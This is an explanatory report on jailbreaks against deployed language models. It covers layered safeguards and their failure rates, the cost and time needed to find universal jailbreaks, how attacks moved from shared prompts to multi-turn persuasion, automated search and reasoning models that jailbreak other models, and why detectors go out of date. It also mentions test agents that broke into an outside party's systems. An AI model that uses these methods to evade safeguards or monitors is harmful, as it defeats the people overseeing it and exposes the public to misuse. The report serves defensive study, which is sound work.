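# Jailbreak attacks on deployed language models: how they change, how fast defences are bypassed, and the case for continued human monitoring

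## What jailbreaks, safeguards and monitoring are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it does something its safeguards exist to prevent. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, take in text and produce text. Many now also act as agents, browsing the web, running code or sending email on a user's behalf. The companies that make them forbid some uses, such as getting help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop such misuse. Some writers say "bypass" instead of "jailbreak", and Anthropic's notice *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

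Two organisations are usually responsible for a model in use. The provider makes the model and serves it to customers. The deployer uses it in a product or service, such as a bank that builds a help desk on Claude. One, both or neither may have people monitoring what the system does.

### One request, four layers

A user might paste in the source code of a web shop's payment page, ask the model to find a security flaw in it, and then ask for a program that exploits the flaw. Professional testers do this every week with the owner's permission, but thieves also do it without permission. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic classifies this kind of work as "high-risk dual use" and says that the honest case differs from the criminal one only in who is asking and with what authority.

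The first safeguard is the model itself, which providers train to decline forbidden requests. The model can use its full understanding of the conversation to decide whether to refuse. But it has only the conversation to go on, so if a user claims to own the shop, it cannot check. The attacker is also trying to persuade the model itself. Other safeguards can help. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a stricter refusal setting that the company turns on for accounts it already considers risky.

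The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block or flag the harmful ones. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies which kind of threat the answer falls under and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of text. When their pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text while a separate check decides whether to release it. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that when one of the model's classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice.

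Classifiers cover the topics their makers built them for and little else. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, don't cover fraud and scams unless malware is involved. Classifiers also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic accepts more false positives in order to miss fewer harmful requests. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the blocked range still gets only harmless material. As a result, security testers who have the system owner's permission can have legitimate requests blocked, because neither the classifiers nor the model can verify who is asking.

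Attackers often rephrase a refused request and try again, and checks on the account can detect the repetition. When an account crosses a set risk threshold, OpenAI sends it to deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it may do, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted researchers, or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is imprecise. A person who spreads attempts across several accounts shows only part of the pattern in each. Thousands of people may also reach a model through one deployer's account, and OpenAI can tell them apart only if the deployer attaches an identifier to each person's traffic.

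The last layer uses stored records. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to its most capable models, and what the models answer, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. One known method sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage or extortion campaign may be detectable only when software compares many exchanges.

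People have a limited role at this stage. Software reads conversations first, and by default no Anthropic employee can open a stored one. A small group of approved reviewers may do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. What they review therefore depends heavily on what the software detects. A jailbreak that fools every classifier raises no flag itself, so there is a better chance of catching it through the failed attempts that came before it.

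Providers cannot review some traffic because they keep no record of it. OpenAI offers eligible business customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request, and the safety systems compatible with that promise have judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that searches for patterns across related interactions but shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert, never the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a counterpart that sends flags to the customer, whose own employees then handle them. In both arrangements, the people who can read a suspicious conversation work for the customer. Until Anthropic's system is ready, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use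 even Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, in internal applications without stored records, though the real-time classifiers still apply.

Providers stack these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes, a strategy they call defence in depth. If, for illustration, refusal training and classifiers each missed one attack in 100 and failed independently, one attack in 10,000 would get past both. If the same attacks got past both, the figure would stay at one in 100. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep their failures from coinciding. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with probability *p* of success on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000 and a thousand attempts, that is about 9.5 per cent. Software can make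 a thousand attempts with little effort, so protection depends heavily on whether a person or an automated system stops them early.

What counts as a jailbreak also depends on how much of the stack is tested. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as prompts that get round refusal training, and its main jailbreak tests run the model without the production classifiers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes testers who pose as attackers and try to get past a company's safeguards as a whole. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in tests like OpenAI's but fail against the actual product.

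### Failures that resemble jailbreaks

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interests. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. OpenAI calls this "indirect" injection. It also tests a "direct" kind, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, and that is much closer to a jailbreak. The distinction matters for monitoring because banning the user's account stops a jailbreaker but punishes the victim of an indirect injection.

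People can misuse open-weight models without a jailbreak. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, the numbers set by training, and run it outside the provider's control. Basic techniques can then remove the trained refusals cheaply, as UK AISI notes, and whoever runs the model can disable any extra monitors. The provider cannot fix copies that people already have. A deployer can still put its own classifiers and staff around an open-weight model, but the four layers above give no protection against someone who downloads one to misuse it.

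A model can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a separate risk from malicious use and gives an example in which AI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into an outside party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company involved. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and actions for steps outside the user's instructions, such as destructive changes that nobody requested. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. On some of the connections that programmers use, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the task, and on one it does not run.

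These failures can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log shows the same deletion whether the user tricked the agent, the agent followed instructions on a web page, or it misjudged its task. Someone has to find out which of these happened before choosing a remedy.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific forbidden behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. For example, a school might give its pupils a homework assistant with safeguards that forbid it to give finished answers in any subject. One pupil discovers that if she submits a half-solved quadratic equation and asks the assistant to mark her work, it fills in the missing lines. Her jailbreak is narrow because it doesn't work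 for essays or chemistry. Another pupil finds a universal jailbreak, an opening message that gets the assistant to write full answers to whatever he asks, in every subject, for the rest of the session.

A jailbreak is called "universal" if it works across a range of requests on a given model, even if it fails on other models. When UK AISI measures how long it takes to find a strong universal jailbreak, it also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, because a jailbreak that works on every request but produces nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

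Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin, the material blocked only as a precaution. If the school's assistant refused to give the dates of battles out of caution, a pupil who got it to give the date of Waterloo would have bypassed the safeguard without causing harm. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of danger. This problem became very public when the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass.

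### Where a person can stand

Human monitoring means that people review what a deployed system is asked and what it does, during use or afterwards. They must also have the power to act on what they find. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that combines monitoring with intervention, and they insist that an organisation must assign it to somebody. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to respond.

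A person can oversee an AI system by approving an action before it happens. Agents that ask their users for permission work this way, which makes the user the overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Prior approval is the only form of oversight that lets a person prevent an individual harm entirely, but it is also the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many requests. And if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

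A person can instead watch the system as it runs and interrupt it if necessary. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, automated monitoring covers the model's work and pages staff who can stop it. This avoids delaying every step, but the person depends on the alarm to distinguish bad actions from merely unusual ones. Interrupting the system also doesn't undo what it has already done.

A person can also review conversations after they end. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI statistics assistant. The tutors had a quota of at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on what the assistant had got wrong. Such a reviewer can read whole conversations, compare them and find faults that no single exchange reveals. But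 by then, the student who received a bad explanation has long since left. In this case, the feedback also changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality first.

The labels for these positions vary. Most authors call approval "in the loop". Faas and colleagues call both live watching and later review "on the loop", following a taxonomy that Baum and Laux set out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). In their taxonomy, a person whose approval the process requires is part of the process, and only someone outside the process who can correct it exercises oversight in the strict sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and look at overall performance.

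Unattended operation is the absence of all three, so nobody reviews the system's actions in time to stop or repair harm. A system can have excellent classifiers and complete logs and still run unattended. A deployer that stores every conversation but never reads one is running its system unattended, and an approver who clicks "yes" without reading comes close. How quickly someone must review an action depends on the harm. A shop can reverse a mistaken refund a week later, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has copied them.

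Both providers concede that blocking will sometimes fail. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for every model of this type. Attacks that get through therefore have to be detected, and automated systems already do most of this, across far more traffic than any staff could read. But developers built these systems around the attacks they knew of or could imagine. If attacks keep changing, whether an organisation can safely rely on automated safeguards alone depends on whether people catch what the software misses early enough to matter.

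## How hard models are to break, in hours, dollars and success rates

Testers mainly measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by the share of attacks that succeed, the time a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak, or the money an attacker would have to spend on the search. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In April 2026, experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. At the end of June, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 prepared attacks against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

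### Success rates and repeated tries

Testers use different denominators to calculate attack success rates, so one model can have several rates at once. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports the share of requests in its own set of jailbreak tests that a model refuses. FAR.AI counts how many of 72 forbidden requests in a subject each attack gets a model to answer.

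Attackers can try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and about 95 per cent after 300.

In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4 per cent for requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. If attempts are independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini. This difference matters much more for a person typing a dozen prompts than for software making hundreds of attempts, because after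 100 attempts the chances are 76 per cent on Astra and 99.7 per cent on Gemini.

Real attempts are not independent, though. A classifier that detects an attack will usually block it again, so repeating it gains little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. Skill also varies, so a single success rate overstates what most beginners can do and understates what an expert can. One set of figures on Gray Swan's tracker covers 5.7 million messages that 4,508 people sent to 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of attempts succeeded. If everyone had shared that rate, 94 per cent of the people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average.

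The formula also assumes that nobody intervenes. If a provider bans an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker who succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a less than 10 per cent chance of success before the ban, compared with 63 per cent over 100 attempts. An attacker who can open new accounts can make some of the attempts that the ban would have prevented.

Success rates depend on the attack as much as on the model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4 per cent when they used a simple attack with the same short piece of text every time.

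According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that the model is more robust over longer series of steps. These results are good evidence that the company's training improved. But OpenAI chose the attacks, and the refusal rate would probably fall if it added stronger ones, so the 91.5 per cent figure is of little use for comparing Astra with another company's model.

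Refusal rates alone also favour models that refuse too much. A model that declined every request would be safe from jailbreaks but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that accounts for this by testing harmful and harmless requests of the same type. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

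Deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak takes judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 performs only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because its classifiers pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the weaker model. A tester who gets a useful answer has to establish which model wrote it before counting it as a success against Fable 5.

### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures effort by how long an expert must work to find a universal jailbreak. By its December 2025 report, it had found one for every system it had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. For another leading model, released six months later, the expert had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

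Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the topics companies defend most heavily. They measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The improvement is real, but two unnamed systems are not enough to establish a trend across the industry.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the institute called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on what attackers already know. The 10-minute result was so short because somebody else had already done the work and published it. Otherwise, the same safeguards might have appeared much stronger. Attack time also depends on the tester's skill and tools, and it leaves out the computing used by an automated search. It covers only the person who finds the jailbreak, while anyone who receives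 a copy can use it at once, until the provider fixes the weakness.

The GPT-5.5 result shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute could not verify whether the final configuration stopped the attack, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

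According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and apparently didn't make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

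The six hours for a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about whether defences are improving, because the models and requests differ too much from those behind the earlier figures. It is close to the seven hours from 2025, which would suggest that progress has stopped, but that figure was for biology. Davies reported that harmful requests outside biology took his team only about 10 minutes on one model, and six hours would be a large improvement on that.

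### The price of a universal jailbreak

Expert time is scarce, so it is hard to test many models under the same conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work and expressed the result in dollars. The FAR.AI team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software to combine them. A single attack might combine a misleading framing of the request, an invented persona and disguised text. The team drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

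Each attack had to pass three rounds against a given model in a given subject. The subjects were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, plus hacking. In the first round, an attack had to work on at least four of eight forbidden requests, and in the second, on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The third round used all 72 requests in the subject. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of those 72, even if it did so in only one subject.

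The July 2026 results fell into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 if one exists |
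| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 if one exists |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. The red-teamer mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found, but was much more efficient. An experienced attacker would therefore probably pay less than the costs in the table.

The prices need some unpacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account, gives a price of just $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking. The technical report also contains an estimate of $206 for the same model and subject. The lower figure is a simple average, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one describes an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and searches for it one candidate at a time. In outline:

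cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

The calculation also discounts near-duplicates, because variations on one idea are not separate weaknesses. It assumes that the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and runs only the promising ones on about 100. If the attacker instead tests every candidate in full, the estimate rises from $206 to $954. The order of the models stayed the same throughout, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any individual price.

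The $14,200 figure is a minimum cost, because FAR.AI had no successes from which to calculate an average. It comes from using the repeated-tries formula in reverse. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind work, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. FAR.AI converts that limit into a cost. The same minimum appears for every model and subject in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of each model's safeguards.

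Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be weaker in biology than their zeros imply, because the software that graded the answers missed many successful jailbreaks. In a check against 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks overall and 33 per cent of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes uniformly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent bar. The misses cannot be quite that uniform, because the same method recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

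Dollar figures also leave out most of what an attacker needs. FAR.AI counted only the charges for using the models and assumed that the attacker already had its software. Building that software, or choosing good attacks without it, takes skilled labour. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and did not test the models as agents.

FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance, so its biggest omission is adaptive search, which adjusts an attack according to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a test that excluded the attacks most likely to beat them. Their result also doesn't settle the dispute over a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after launch, which Anthropic denied, according to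 SecurityWeek.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two GPT-5.5 results. UK AISI's experts developed an attack for that particular system, while FAR.AI used attacks it had prepared for use on any model. OpenAI had also updated its safeguards between the two tests, so some of the difference may be due to better protection, but the published results don't show how much.

The leaderboard is still useful, because a model that falls to cheap, prepared attacks is clearly weak, whatever a more skilled attacker could do. FAR.AI calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A separate ranking in security vendor F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) gives a similar result, with Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

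### Differences by provider, topic and access

UK AISI's testers also found large gaps between providers. Davies said recent models from different companies could take his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its systems get the strongest ones. Timm and colleagues agree, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on layered safeguards for more than a year before their models passed the July test, and that other developers could copy methods the two companies have already described publicly.

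Differences within a single model can be just as large. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. One reason is that classifiers cover only a narrow range of topics. UK AISI also suggests that topics with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without frustrating honest users. Coverage can have gaps even within a protected topic. UK AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

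A new release can resist jailbreaks better in one subject and worse in another. Ten of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company could truthfully advertise the improvement in biology even if the model had become easier to break overall.

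Access also affects how easily a model can be broken. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. UK AISI found that open-weight models were much quicker to attack than well-defended closed models, but about as quick as closed models from less careful providers or closed models on less protected topics. Closed models also become more vulnerable when a provider lets customers train them further or offers an interface without some of the usual safeguards.

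*Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's test of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that low-skill attackers bypassed its safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

One possible defence for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported testing this on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and affected little else, but further training might restore what it had removed. Those were specialised biology models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

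### More capable models are not automatically safer

UK AISI found little evidence that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. It ran a public competition with Gray Swan, the Agent Security Challenge, in which people attacked AI models in a range of situations. The institute then compared each model's average resistance to a selection of the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was very weak, with an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness.

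Davies pointed out that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the effect was tiny compared with the fortyfold difference his team had measured between two models. Capability can also help an attacker, because a strong model may understand a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it does not. The user and the model can then exchange forbidden material unnoticed.

Capability may still matter. Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, because they have more chance to notice a deceptive request. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to new training techniques, which may work better on a model that understands more. The correlation covers only the models and attacks in one competition, held before the 2026 models existed. It is good evidence that companies can't rely on capability alone, but weak evidence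 about what they could achieve by deliberately using capability for defence.

### Why reports of progress and failure can both be true

Davies observed that company documents, academic papers and social media posts often give opposite impressions of how hard models are to break. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of harmful output, since how well a model is protected varies from one kind to another. A company may correctly report that its biology safeguards now withstand hours of expert attack, while a user gets the same model to produce abusive text in a few minutes.

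Jailbreaking can take more effort than it used to even if every model can still be broken. UK AISI's experts jailbroke one model in 10 minutes and another in more than seven hours. Seven hours is enough to discourage many casual users and to give a provider time to notice repeated failures. It is a small obstacle for a criminal group or a government, especially if the resulting jailbreak works on many requests.

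The protection this extra effort provides depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants help that several models can give will look for the weakest one, so strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little good if Grok 4.5 can provide the same answer. FAR.AI bases its case for a common minimum standard on this point. But some abilities are at first limited to the most capable models, and an attacker who wants those abilities has to get past those models' safeguards. UK AISI calls the resulting delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

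Safeguards on closed models may not delay hacking misuse for long, because people no longer need to break them once an open-weight model has the same capability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

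## How attacks change and why detectors go out of date

A model can become easier to jailbreak without changing, because attackers find new methods. The jailbreaks that spread in 2023 were mostly fixed texts that anyone could copy. Since then, attackers have also split requests across long conversations, used software to search for prompts that work, and used other AI models to carry out the whole attack. The older methods haven't disappeared, and a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor in 2026. But a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss a new kind.

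### Prompts copied between users

In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people shared jailbreaks much as they shared other useful prompts. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They found that 1,405 of the prompts were jailbreaks and identified 803 accounts that had posted at least one.

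Most of the people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 79 per cent of the accounts shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

Writing a jailbreak didn't take much expertise either. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people from varied backgrounds tried to write one. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a later study of people who attack language models, reports that participants without technical training could write jailbreaks effectively. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

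Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these families circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days, probably because people pass on what works. New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family took more than 100 days to spread beyond Discord, where its users had asked each other not to post it publicly to avoid detection. A provider that watches only public forums would have learned of that family months late.

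The team also tested whether the prompts worked, trying 55 from the larger families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The prompts succeeded on 69 per cent of attempts against the March 2023 version, 67 per cent against the June version and only 10 per cent against the November version. A typical prompt in this collection therefore still worked after the June update but stopped working by the November one. The earlier rates overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the test included subjects such as legal and financial advice, and the March version answered 41 per cent of the questions without a jailbreak.

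The November version seems to have detected the jailbreak texts more than the harm in the questions. It refused even when the researchers combined the texts with harmless questions such as "what is the result of 1 + 1". Rewording the texts restored much of their earlier success. The most effective prompt worked 48 per cent of the time against the November version, and 86 per cent after the researchers altered a tenth of the words. Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without any changes.

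### Persuasion and automated search

A jailbreak prompt with fixed wording is easy to share, but a detector can learn to recognise it. Attackers can avoid this by spreading a request over a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. A classifier that judges each message separately may flag none of them. Classifying the whole conversation helps, but this requires training examples of whole conversations, and most jailbreak collections consist of single messages.

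Automated search meant attackers had to write much less by hand. *Don't Listen To Me* describes an early prototype that generated jailbreak prompts automatically. Other programs made small changes to a text, checked whether the model complied and kept the changes that helped. Some of these produced strings of nonsense, which a filter for unnatural text can catch easily. Programs that use a language model to rewrite the text produce readable prompts, so that filter is little use against them. By 2026, FAR.AI's software could draw on more than 100 million combinations of known techniques.

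### AI models as attackers

Automated search still needs a person to design it. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether ordinary AI models could plan and carry out an attack themselves. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The researchers gave each attacker instructions and a forbidden request, then let it talk to a target model for ten turns without further supervision. Each attacker tried 70 requests on each of nine targets, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, for a total of 25,200 messages.

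Three AI models graded the targets' answers for harm from 0 to 5. An answer scored 5 only if it gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 answers by hand, and their scores closely matched the models'.

The published success rate of 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 requests produced an answer with the top score of 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Any particular attack was much less likely to succeed. Even for cybercrime, the subject with the most top scores, only about 8 per cent of individual answers scored 5, although that figure includes answers from the harmless opening turns.

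Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90 per cent of the requests, GPT-4o to 61 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet to about 3 per cent. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B on only 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Two control experiments suggest that the attackers' reasoning mattered. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target gave top-scoring answers only about 4 per cent of the time. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, only four of 900 answers scored 5.

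Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking other models' safeguards. The controls show that reasoning helps an attacker, but four attackers are too few to establish a trend, and Qwen3 235B mostly failed despite being a reasoning model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover 2026, describes attackers with only about a billion parameters that could jailbreak much larger models after special training. Training a model specifically to attack others may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

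The attacks also took more human work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. Once good instructions exist, though, others can copy them as easily as people copied prompts in 2023. Copied instructions would also be harder to detect than copied prompts, because the target doesn't receive the instructions, only a newly worded conversation each time.

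In these experiments, the attackers mostly used strategies their instructions had suggested and added few of their own, so a detector that recognises a strategy might last longer than one that recognises particular words. In a smaller test, the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then produced a top-scoring answer. They did not test how much the reminder would interfere with ordinary use.

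### What drift does to a detector

Makers of antivirus software also face changing attacks. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, defines "concept drift" as a change over time in the data a classifier receives, often between its training and its use. Some malware authors submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise the code until nothing detects it. A detector trained before those revisions gradually gets worse, even though the detector itself has not changed. Jailbreak detectors go out of date in the same way when attacks stop resembling the ones they were trained on.

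A small amount of change can do a lot of damage. A detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates for each kind of attack, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall miss rate = (share of old attacks × miss rate on old) + (share of new attacks × miss rate on new)

Suppose a detector misses 0.2 per cent of familiar attacks and half of a new kind. If the new kind grows from none to a tenth of all attacks, the overall miss rate rises from 0.2 per cent to about 5.2 per cent (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 50), which is about 26 times as high. The provider's statistics may not show this rise, because they usually count only the attacks the detector caught.

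Drift also makes some tests misleading. If researchers train a detector on a random sample of a year's attacks and test it on the rest, the training data will include attacks from the same months as the test attacks. A deployed detector doesn't have this advantage, because it faces attacks that appear after its training. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes how Pendlebury and colleagues showed that tests which ignore dates make malware detectors look better than they are. A fair test uses earlier attacks for training and later ones for testing.

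The usual remedy in malware detection is to retrain the detector regularly on new samples labelled by experts. This works, but *Trident* calls it costly and time-consuming. For a chatbot with millions of users, people could label only a tiny fraction of the traffic, so a detector that could label the rest itself would be very useful.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on prompts dated February to December 2023. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. Every jailbreak is universal and consists of a single message. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

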